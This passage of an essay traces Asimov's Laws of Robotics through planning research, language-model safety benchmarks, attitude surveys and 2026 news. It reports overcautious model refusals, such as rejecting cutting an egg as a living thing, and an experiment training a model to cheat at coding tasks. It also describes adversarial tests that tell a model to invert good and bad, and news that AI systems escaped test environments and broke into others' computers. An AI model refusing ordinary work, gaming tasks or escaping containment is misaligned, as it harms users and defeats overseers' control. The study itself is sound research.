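A year after Clarke's first article, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried in *The First Law of Robotics* to turn part of the First Law into something a program could check. They worked with planning programs, which take a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable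 files.

They defined two kinds of constraint. In both, C is a condition that can be true or false of a thing x.

- dont-disturb(C): if C(x) is true before the plan starts, C(x) must be true after every step.
- restore(C): if C(x) is true before the plan starts, C(x) must be true after the last step, unless the order itself requires it to be false.

The first overrides orders, as the First Law does. Orders override the second, which covers tidiness, such as closing drawers and hanging up phones.

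Suppose the disk is 94 per cent full, and one file, a paper that nobody has backed up, takes up 6 per cent of it. The owner has set dont-disturb with C as "x still exists or x is on tape". The planner compares the effects of each action it considers with every constraint. Deleting the paper would make both halves of C false, so the planner has to find a way to avoid this or reject the action. It can copy the paper to tape and then delete it, which brings the disk to 88 per cent. If there were no tape drive and no other file to delete, it would not carry out the order.

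This is a real override, and it takes little computation, because the time to check each new action grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni preferred it to giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, because an agent looking for the best outcome may have to examine every possible plan.

This approach requires somebody to write down each harm in advance. The agent protects the paper because its owner thought of backups, but nothing would stop it from emailing the same paper to a rival. The pothole example shows a subtler problem. If "the road is clear" is a dont-disturb constraint, the robot is not allowed to bring the steamroller onto the road, so it can't do the repair. If it is a restore constraint, the robot can do the repair and clear the road afterwards, but the planner drops any clean-up task it cannot manage, so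 the steamroller could be left on the road.

Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that only its own actions change the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Asimov's plots depend on these assumptions being false. Speedy's owners don't know about the gas, and the robots in *The Naked Sun* don't know about the poison.

They left the inaction clause out of their program. Their constraints compare the world with its state when the order arrived, so the agent must not make things worse but need not repair what is already wrong. They considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would stop a man from deleting his own files. But the agent would not know what he was trying to do and might tidy up while he was still working, which they guessed users would find extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete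 information might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. Williamson's humanoids avoid this problem only because there are so many of them.

### Duties for the people in charge

A robot can also appear to keep the First Law without detecting people. Robin Murphy, who studied rescue robots in the field, described a case in a CRASAR post of August 2009, *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*. A researcher had told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, but it was only avoiding sources of heat. Such a robot would also avoid a radiator, and it might run into somebody whose thick coat hid their body heat.

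Murphy and David Woods proposed replacement laws that year. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to people according to their roles, so it could ignore a hacker or ask a junior employee to have a superior confirm an order. The last lets a robot protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

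The argument for moving the duty from robots to people is that the law already treats a robot as a product. After an accident, investigators look for the person who set it up badly or failed to stop it. The change also deals with some of Asimov's villains. The makers of Nestor 10 would have broken the new first law as soon as they sent out robots with half of a safety rule missing, whatever the robots did afterwards. If robots responded to people according to their roles, a thief could not steal one by telling it to follow him.

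Making the designer fully responsible for a robot still leaves the original problem of deciding what the robot should do. If a confused patient orders it to unlock the front door at three in the morning, the designer must have already built in a response, and "the highest standards" does not specify what that response should be.

### The Laws as instructions to a language model

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2009 roboticists explained why they could not build in Asimov's Laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Engineers can now put the Laws, exactly as Asimov wrote them, into the instructions of a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer in ordinary language. The fuzzy generalities that Clarke foresaw have become usable, and researchers can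 measure how much difference they make.

The Google DeepMind team behind that work also tested models on science fiction. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model list 824 works in which a robot or computer makes an important decision. Most were novels, films and television programmes, but 95 were scientific books. The model then wrote 9,056 questions about those decisions and 53,384 possible answers, including what the machine did and better or worse alternatives. It recalled the works without access to their texts and made some mistakes. For example, it described the defence computer in *The Terminator* as attacking humanity for the planet's sake, but in the film the computer is defending itself.

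The scores come from a much smaller set of 51 questions and 264 answers, based on five works of fiction (*R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*) and one non-fiction book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people labelled each answer as desirable or undesirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. A model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then judged the same answers. It had to decide whether each answer was desirable when it was given no rules, and whether the answer broke the rules when it was given a rule set.

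The judges approved of only 21.2 per cent of what the machines in the original works did. The model agreed with the judges on 79.4 per cent of answers without rules and 91.0 per cent with the Three Laws. Guessing would have scored about 52 per cent.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried an "adversary" setting, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to strictly follow any rules it had. The table shows percentage agreement with human judges in both settings. The wider test adds questions about pictures, injuries and further dilemmas to the science fiction questions.

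| Rules given to the model | Science fiction, normal | Science fiction, adversary | Wider test, normal | Wider test, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 23.3 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Three Laws | 91.0 | 70.9 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Three Laws, rewritten once by a model | 95.8 | 45.0 | 83.0 | 56.5 |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, rewritten ten times | 91.5 | 92.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |

#### What the scores compare

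Comparing 21.2 with 79.4 per cent is of limited use because the figures measure different things. The first is the share of fictional machines' decisions that people approved of, and the second is the share of answers that a model labelled correctly. HAL had to decide what to do about Bowman, while the model only had to say whether leaving him outside was acceptable. Writers also choose moments when something goes wrong, so a low score for fictional machines is unsurprising.

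The questions make the task easier still by stating what the machine has done. In the one based on *2001*, the computer announces that it has faked a report, killed an astronaut and decided to keep the other one out. A model given this confession can easily infer that it should open the door. A ship's computer would have to recognise its own conduct as murder without anybody describing it that way, while under instructions that encouraged secrecy.

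Some of the improvement from the Three Laws may come from asking whether an answer breaks a rule instead of whether it is desirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is usually easier to judge. The Laws themselves may not matter much, because a single line, "Do what is best for humanity", also scored 91.0 per cent in the normal setting. It scored only 44.4 per cent in the adversary setting, presumably because a model that has swapped good and bad also reverses the meaning of "best", which is easier to reverse than that of "injure".

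The paper's summary leads with a score of 95.8 per cent, which is weaker evidence than the 91.0 per cent for Asimov's original Laws. The higher score came from a version of the Laws that a model had rewritten to remove ethical problems, and it was only nine answers ahead of the original out of 189. The researchers tried 182 rule sets, so the best score is likely to be partly luck. The rewritten Laws did slightly worse than Asimov's in the wider test, 83.0 per cent against 85.1, which supports this suspicion.

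The researchers also had the model sort the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8 per cent, followed by sacrificing some people for a greater total good at 14.6 and conflicting goals at 11.9. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent. Nobody checked these labels against the books, and the works come from many decades, so the ranking is only a rough guide. But it does suggest that characters like Nestor 10, the Machines and Speedy are more common in science fiction than machines that simply want to survive.

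#### Kitchens, wet floors and hospital records

The wider test mostly covers everyday situations. Researchers took injury reports from about a hundred American hospitals and had a model turn them into questions, such as whether to slice carrots without the guard or leave a mopped school corridor without a warning sign. They also added hazards, including a chainsaw on a table, to photographs of homes and offices.

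The Three Laws helped much less here, raising agreement by 1.5 points in the normal setting. A set of 128 rules based on the altered photographs had the best average over both settings, 84.3 per cent, and scored 87.7 in the normal setting. On the injury questions alone, which concern everyday accidents, the Laws had a small effect that varied by model. They lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised that of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from 90.6 to 92.0. A set of six rules raised Gemini's agreement to 94.7.

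Longer rule sets do clearly better in the adversary setting. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" can be applied without judging what is good or bad, so a model that has the two reversed can still follow it. The adversary instruction resembles a harmful order from someone who has gained control of the robot. However, the test is easier than a real attack, because the instruction also told the model to respect its rules, which a real attacker would leave out.

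The Three Laws take up 370 characters, while the 128 science fiction rules, after ten rewritings, run to more than 309,000, about the length of a short novel. A committee would struggle to review that much text, and a robot would have to process it before acting. Clarke had warned that adding laws to fill gaps would create new complications. The scores don't show that the extra rules did much harm, but they measure agreement on single answers, and Sermanet and colleagues accept that rules in a long set may overlap or conflict.

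Surgery has been used to argue for rewriting Asimov's Laws. A robot that may not injure a human being might refuse to cut a patient open, even to save his life. One model's proposed revision replaces the ban with a duty to minimise harm. This would allow surgery, but it would also allow the robot to injure one person to spare others, as the Machines do in "The Evitable Conflict".

### The Laws as a training exercise

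In these tests, a model reads the rules as instructions each time it answers. Kolář, in *Emergent Alignment* (June 2026), used the rules during training instead. Earlier research had found that a model trained to cheat at programming tasks can start giving unethical answers on unrelated subjects. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat in this way and tried to prevent those unethical answers.

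A frozen copy of the model checked answers against the Three Laws and labelled each one ethical, neutral or non-ethical. When an answer failed, the copy wrote a better one, and the pair became a training example that made the better answer more likely. The training minimised

total loss = task loss + 0.1 × preference loss

where the task loss is low when the model has learned the programming task, and the preference loss is low when it favours the better answers. The small weight kept the ethical lessons from getting in the way of the programming.

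A larger model then scored the answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average score was 91 out of 100 with the self-check and 85 without it. The tested model learned to cheat at programming equally well with or without it. The larger model often gave 85 or 90 to answers in which Kolář could find nothing wrong, so it is hard to tell what a six-point difference means for behaviour.

Kolář also tried four other standards or wordings in place of the Three Laws. These included the "Four Laws" (Asimov's three, preceded by the Zeroth Law), what Jesus would do, and what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The choice made a negligible difference, which suggests that Asimov's wording has no special merit, at least for this purpose. The model had presumably learned from its original training what people consider decent, and almost any respectable standard could bring that out.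 The experiment provides little evidence about the Zeroth Law, because none of the 24 questions is known to set humanity against an individual.

The instructions for writing better answers oddly require that an answer comply with all three Laws and not be a refusal. That may suit harmless questions, but a Three Laws robot sometimes has to refuse. The First Law ranks above the Second so that the robot will refuse orders that would harm people.

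### From a written answer to a moving machine

Sermanet and colleagues tested a model under more realistic conditions, in a video call. They gave it a set of rules and a live view of a table, and asked about using the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. The model identified the tool as a knife, allowed its use on a banana and rejected its use on a human hand. On another occasion it rejected cutting the banana because fruit is fragile, and it rejected cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. Each refusal follows from a sensible rule, but together such refusals would make it hard for a household robot to prepare food.

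They also took seven dangerous driving commands from earlier research, including running into a pedestrian and ignoring a stop sign. They assumed that an attacker had already made the car's main model issue each command, and had a second model check it against photographs of the road. When instructed to reason step by step and treat the scene as real, the second model caught all seven commands without any rules and five with the Four Laws added. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the model may have caught fewer with the Laws because they forbid injury and do not mention traffic signals. A model that follows them closely may pass a command to drive through a red light if nobody is in the way.

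In these tests the model has time to answer, and a wrong answer hurts nobody. A robot in a kitchen also has to notice the child behind the door, predict where she will run and stop its arm before it reaches her. A model that gives the right answer about the child can still fail at any of these. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but have not built, a separate, protected "safety brain" that would hold the rules and check every command before it reaches the robot's body. It would serve the same purpose as an interlock that cuts a machine's power when someone opens a factory gate, but it would have to interpret the scene first.

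## Surveys and experiments on fiction and what people expect of robots

Robert S. Lee published "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution" in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970, thirty years after Asimov's robots first appeared in print. Lee asked Americans how far they agreed with a series of statements about computers. According to Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, he found two separate sets of beliefs, one that treats the computer as an instrument of human purposes and another that treats it as a relatively autonomous entity. Later researchers usually call these the "beneficial tool" and "awesome thinking machine" views.

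### Lee's two views of the computer

Lee found that the two views were independent, so people who thought computers useful were no more or less likely than others to think them autonomous. If, to use invented numbers, 70 people in 100 thought computers useful and 40 thought them autonomous, about 28 would hold both views. Lee's result shows that some people did hold both, and so thought of a computer much as Asimov thought of a robot, as a tool with a mind. It does not show where they got the idea.

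His statements do not cover novels, films or magazines, or whether a computer would carry out a harmful order. The closest is "Someday in the future, these machines may be running our lives for us". A reader of "With Folded Hands" and someone who had just argued with the tax office might agree with it for the same reason, so agreement would not show that fiction had influenced the answer.

The wording of the questionnaire may also have affected the answers. One statement calls computers "electronic brain machines" and describes them as strange and frightening. The phrase "electronic brain", which appeared in the headlines that Martin collected from 1946, implies that the machine thinks. Some respondents who seemed to believe in thinking machines may only have been going along with the phrase.

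Later researchers reused Lee's statements and got different results. When P. R. Morrison repeated the study in 1983 with students at the University of New England in Australia, the largest factor consisted of fears that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people, prove unreliable and gain power over individuals' lives. People may have become more afraid after 1970, but the difference could equally be due to the change of sample, because Morrison's respondents were students in another country.

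The word "largest" can also be misleading. A factor is a group of statements that people tend to answer alike, and it is large if it accounts for much of the variation between people's answers. It can therefore be large because people disagree about it. Fear would be a very large factor if half the students were terrified of computers and half were not worried at all, but it would not appear as a factor if every student were equally terrified, because their answers would not vary.

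### Obedient computers in the wrong hands

In 1984, Noble and O'Connor put fifteen statements, some from Lee and some from a later study, to people using a new computer catalogue at the same Australian university's library. Their survey, published in 1986, used the 271 replies left after they discarded about a third as incomplete or careless. Distrust was again the largest factor, explaining 17.9 per cent of the variation, against 13.9 per cent for positive acceptance. Yet the average respondent rejected several of the distrustful statements.

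The table gives average scores for six of the statements, apparently on a seven-point scale. Low scores must mean agreement, because otherwise these library users would have denied that computers mattered to space flight.

| Statement about computers | Average score |
|---|---|
| They are very important to the "man-in-space" programme | 1.8 |
| They can be used for evil purposes in the wrong hands | 3.1 |
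| They can make serious mistakes by ignoring the human factor | 4.1 |
| They are programmed to act as if they always know best | 4.5 |
| They have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter | 5.7 |
| They can make important decisions better than people | 5.8 |

Two of these statements resemble dangers in the robot stories. One describes a computer that serves evil purposes in the wrong hands. Such a computer does what its user wants, like the robots that commit a poisoning in *The Naked Sun*. The other describes a computer with a mind that its user cannot alter, which is more like HAL. The library users agreed far more readily with the first statement, which suggests that they worried more about people misusing computers than about computers disobeying.

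The comparison is not quite fair, because the first statement is only that misuse can happen, which is hard to deny, while the second is that computers already have minds of their own. Both also belong to the distrust factor, so people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The difference between a machine that obeys the wrong person and one that obeys nobody may not have mattered much to many of them.

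Their general opinions of computers also tell us little about how they treated the machine in front of them, since someone who suspects computers of having too much power may still want to use one to find a book. Noble and O'Connor found a wide range of trust and distrust among the same people, 95.6 per cent of whom accepted the new catalogue.

### Where obedience fits among hopes and fears

Researchers who study the stories themselves can say more about fiction, though less about its audience. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fictional and factual, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

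- People hope for much longer lives, but fear that they will lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- They hope for a life free of work, which the scheme calls "ease", but fear that nobody will need them.
- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that they will come to prefer machines to each other.
- They hope for power over others, or "dominance", but fear an "uprising" in which that power turns on them.

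Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope with its fear. The humanoids illustrate this by fulfilling both within two days. Underhill's neighbours get a life without work, but because they cannot tell the machines to stop, they also get a life in which nobody needs them.

Disobedient machines such as HAL fit most obviously under uprising. But in this scheme a machine can also do harm while giving people what they ask for, if they grow dependent on perfectly obedient servants or prefer a robot's company to their families'. Control in Cave and Dihal's sense therefore covers more than obedience, because a person may be able to switch off a robot at any time but no longer want to.

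The scheme sorts stories by what people gain or lose, so it is less useful for explaining why a machine went wrong. In "Computers Don't Argue" a man dies although every computer follows its instructions. He does not lose his job to a machine or prefer its company, and no computer rises against him. The SciFi-Benchmark sorts fictional decisions by cause, and its most common kind of failure is misinterpreted instructions, which corresponds to none of the four fears. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, an article in *AI & Society*, responds to Cave and Dihal with a gendered reading of their hopes and fears.

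In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal argues that the hopes are unstable because a machine that could fulfil them all would need humanlike qualities, which would also give it the autonomy to refuse. Wiener had made a similar point about clever slaves. Cutie's mutiny fits Dihal's argument, but the humanoids' unfailing service does not.

### What British respondents had heard and what they expected

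In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about the four hopes and four fears. The market research company GfK ran the survey online for the BBC, with 1,078 people from a standing panel of more than 20,000, and weighted the answers to match the population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read eight one-sentence predictions in random order. They said whether they had heard each one in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it likely.

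Respondents answered the last two questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Cave and colleagues counted scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely and scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely. The table leaves out the two predictions about long life and human identity, which have little to do with obedience. All figures are percentages.

| Prediction | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
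|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 | 5 |
| Obsolescence | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 | 12 |
| Gratification | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Alienation | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 | 25 |
| Dominance | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 | 7 |
| Uprising | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 | 16 |

The prediction for ease was that AI might make life easier "because we could ask computers to do more tasks for us", which fairly describes an obedient machine. It was the prediction that most people thought likely, and one of only two in the survey that excited more people than it worried. Respondents were much less happy about machines obeying an army. The prediction for dominance was that smarter weapons would strengthen "our military power", yet twice as many people were concerned as were excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that people may not think of the military as theirs, or may object to machines that choose their own targets.

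For the uprising figure, respondents read that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us", with no mention of uprising or rebellion. Thirty per cent thought this likely, but they may not all have expected disobedience, because a computer can be more powerful than a person and still obey, as Gort does when Helen repeats Klaatu's words. Another 54 per cent gave a middling score or no clear answer. The result shows that concern about powerful computers was common in Britain, but it does not measure how many people expect a robot to refuse an order.

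Nearly 62 per cent also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When Cave and colleagues asked why, respondents blamed companies, governments and scientists who never listened, or said that technology would advance whatever anyone did. Asimov's characters have similarly little influence over the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", but a respondent who thinks that companies will go ahead regardless is complaining about people. A rule like Asimov's Second Law, which requires robots to obey humans, would not help, because the machines might obey perfectly and still take their orders from somebody else.

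#### Signs of fiction in the answers

Fiction appears directly in only one part of the survey, the respondents' own descriptions of AI. Before seeing any predictions, respondents could describe AI as they would to a friend, and 622 did. A quarter of them mentioned robots. Fourteen mentioned fiction, and the works they named were all films or television series: *AI: Artificial Intelligence* six times, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* twice each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* once each.

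Fourteen people would be just over 2 per cent of the 622 descriptions. *Star Trek* is the only title on the list that was on screen before 1969, and the two people who named it may have meant a later series. The *I, Robot* that somebody named was the 2004 film. Nobody named HAL, Robby or a book. This is weak evidence against a lasting influence, however, because the question did not ask about fiction. Someone who got the idea of a thinking robot from a childhood film may describe one decades later without mentioning the film. Cave and colleagues say the number is too small to support a conclusion.

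Differences between groups offer less direct evidence. Among men, 48.0 per cent had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, compared with 39.3 per cent of women. Cave and colleagues suggest that science fiction may explain the gap, since its publishers and film-makers have mostly aimed it at adolescent boys. That is plausible, but the gap was wider for military uses of AI, which 36.9 per cent of men and 22.8 per cent of women had heard about, and men could have learned about those from the news.

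The comparison by social class suggests the opposite. People with less education and lower incomes had heard of the idea of an uprising less often than the other respondents, by 38.7 per cent to 47.1. Cave and colleagues seem to regard them as the likelier readers of British tabloids, which often illustrate even harmless stories about AI with the robot from *The Terminator*. If such pictures spread the idea, these people should have heard of it more often. Neither comparison is conclusive, because nobody asked the respondents which newspapers they read or which films they had seen.

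### From a correlation to an effect

Asking them would have been an improvement, but a survey that measured both reading and attitudes could still mislead. Take an invented population in which half the people are keen on technology. Of the keen people, 70 per cent expect robots to be safe, and of the others, 30 per cent do. Science fiction has no effect on anyone's expectations, but keen people are more likely to read it, so that they make up 80 per cent of its readers and 20 per cent of non-readers. The share who expect safe robots is then

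readers: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 per cent

non-readers: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 per cent

A researcher who compared only these two figures would find a gap of 24 points and might attribute it to Asimov. To remove the gap, she would have to compare keen readers with keen non-readers, and then compare readers with non-readers among everyone else. This controls for enthusiasm if she has measured it, but not for things she hasn't measured, such as having a parent who repairs radios.

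An experiment deals with this problem by assigning stories at random. In an experiment on obedience, half the participants might read "Little Lost Robot" and the other half a story of the same length without robots. Everyone would then answer questions about an order, such as a drunk man telling his household robot to bring him the car keys. With enough participants, both groups would have about the same share of radio repairers and enthusiasts, so a difference in the answers would probably come from the story.

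"Enough" is more than one might think. If about half the people in each group expect the robot to refuse, a researcher needs roughly

n = 3.9/d²

people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual standard of significance. For a difference of 10 percentage points, that is 390 people in each group. With 50 in each group, she could count on detecting only a difference of about 28 points, which is a great deal to ask of one short story.

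She would also have to word the question carefully, because "Would the robot bring the keys?" could refer to a robot in a story, a robot that someone might buy next year, or a robot as it ought to be. A reader of Asimov might well answer that a fictional robot would refuse, a real one would obey, and a decent manufacturer would make the real one behave like the fictional one. If the questionnaire did not separate these meanings, the answers would mostly show how each person had understood the question. The Lee and British questionnaires avoid this problem only because they have no questions about refusal.

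Even a well-designed experiment would measure only the effect of one more story. Many people who have never read Asimov now know that robots in fiction are not supposed to hurt anyone, and both groups in the experiment would include such people. If the first robot story a person encounters has a large effect and the twentieth has hardly any, the experiment would find little difference between the groups, even though fiction had shaped everyone in them. To measure the whole influence of the stories since 1940, a researcher would need a group of people who had grown up without them, and it is no longer obvious where to find one.

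### The Laws in the news in 2026

People still cite Asimov's Laws in public arguments about AI. On 15 September 2026, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that nobody needed the government to explain how to make AI safe. He said the questions "were asked and answered by Isaac Asimov in the 1940s" and that the leading AI companies could "hardcode" the Laws into their models at once. Novak (2026) quoted the post the next day in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, on the technology site Gizmodo, and replied that the Laws would not solve all the potential problems.

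A Russian-language summary of the Gizmodo article, РБК-Украина's *Законы робототехники для ИИ* ("Laws of robotics for AI"), gives three of the objections. The first is that "harm" is hard to define. An AI that broke the banking system and stole billions of dollars would not physically injure anyone, but the results would be catastrophic. The second is that a machine might excuse harm to poor people because the economy already harms them every day. The third is that the Pentagon and other defence ministries oppose bans on autonomous weapons.

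Asimov reached the first objection before Novak did. Herbie counts wounded pride as harm, and the Machines count economic disruption, so a robot with either idea of harm would leave the banks alone. But Herbie's idea leads him to lie to everybody, and the Machines' idea leads them to take over the world economy. Winklevoss would have to say which idea of harm he wanted the companies to hardcode, and the 1940s stories give him good reasons to hesitate over each.

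The objection about weapons seems the strongest of the three, because it would apply even if the Laws were perfectly clear. A customer who wants a machine to kill people does not want it to have the First Law. In "Little Lost Robot", the makers removed half of that Law for a customer who only wanted to get work done. Winklevoss asks what the companies are waiting for. They may be waiting partly because some of their customers would object to the Laws.

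The word "hardcode" is also misleading. Engineers can put the Laws into a language model's instructions, as Sermanet and colleagues did, but the model then interprets them like any other text. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) quotes Cameron Berg, director of the research institute Reciprocal Research, who points out that developers cannot simply tell a model to be "pro-social" whenever the situation calls for it, as they might with ordinary software. He adds, however, that they can increasingly shape a model's dispositions in the later stages of training.

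Despite its title, the Nautilus essay is mostly about the Laws' failures. It notes that the plots of many of the stories depend on how hard it is to define harm or recognise a human, and it describes the Zeroth Law as permission for local atrocities in the name of a greater good. Tait's *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* defends the Laws against the common view that they make good plots but bad safety principles.

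Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, thinks it is time to remember Asimov's Laws, according to HotNews.ro's *„Asimov a avut dreptate”. Avertisment după atacurile recente lansate de modele AI* ("'Asimov was right': a warning after recent attacks by AI models"). He spoke after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their systems had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Inglis compares such a system to a dog in a yard whose owner has told it to hunt rabbits. If the gate is open, the dog will turn up three streets away, perhaps at the primary school, still hunting rabbits. The dog has not disobeyed, but its owner forgot to say where the hunt should end, much as Wiener's factory owner forgot to say when he had enough bottles.

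In the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, the legal scholar Rodrigo Uprimny admires the Laws for their clear wording and clear order of priority. He retells "Runaround" to show that even rules like these produce contradictions in particular cases. He wants similar principles for AI, but doubts that the most powerful states have any interest in agreeing on them.

Teachers and researchers also refer to the Laws. Blank (2026) built practical demonstrations around them in *The Three Laws of AI*, a January lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026) names its robot-safety proposal after Asimov but notes that the Laws served mainly as a literary device. Dihal makes a similar point in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a hundred-page US Navy report refers to the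 Laws.

### Remembering the Laws and being influenced by them

A count of these references would be a poor measure of Asimov's influence because they are not independent of each other. Winklevoss wrote one post, Novak wrote an article about it, and РБК-Украина summarised the article for readers in another country, so the mentions on all three sites came from Winklevoss's remark. A count would also group Winklevoss, who wants to install the Laws, with Novak, who thinks they would not be enough.

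A reference to Asimov also does not show what the writer would have thought without him. Inglis could have reached his worry about the dog and the rabbits from the break-ins alone. Mentioning Asimov lets him explain it quickly, since most readers will recognise the name. Similarly, people call a risky ambition an Icarus story without having learned caution from the Greeks.

The history of a proposed fourth law of robotics shows how hard it is to establish that fiction influenced a later rule that resembles it. In early 2025 the sociologist Dariusz Jemielniak proposed that a robot or AI must not deceive a human by impersonating a human being. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, presented the idea as a response to convincing fake pictures and text, which go beyond Asimov's concern with physical harm and obedience. Nautilus notes that a 1974 novel by the Bulgarian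 writer Lyuben Dilov, *The Way of Icarus*, included a similar law requiring a robot to always identify itself as one. In 2026 disclosure rules of this kind took effect in the European Union and, for companion chatbots, in California.

Nautilus describes the resemblance between Jemielniak's proposal and Dilov's as life imitating art. The dates make that possible, just as they make it possible that McGivern's lazy robot inspired the Three Laws. But anyone fooled by a chatbot might think of making it identify itself, and legislators have long required advertisers and salesmen to say who they are. Only a draft or a speech that gave fiction as the reason would connect the European rule with Dilov or Asimov. The rules also put the duty on companies, whereas Dilov and Asimov put it on the robot.

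References from 2026 have another weakness as evidence about the original stories, because people now meet the Laws in many other places. Nautilus devotes a long paragraph to the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a machine called VIKI sends an army of robots into the streets because it decides that humanity cannot be trusted with its own future. Someone who knows the Laws from that film has learned that they lead to a violent takeover, while someone who read "Robbie" in 1950 learned that a robot nursemaid would save a child from a tractor. Both would recognise the Laws in a survey, but they might expect quite different things from a robot.
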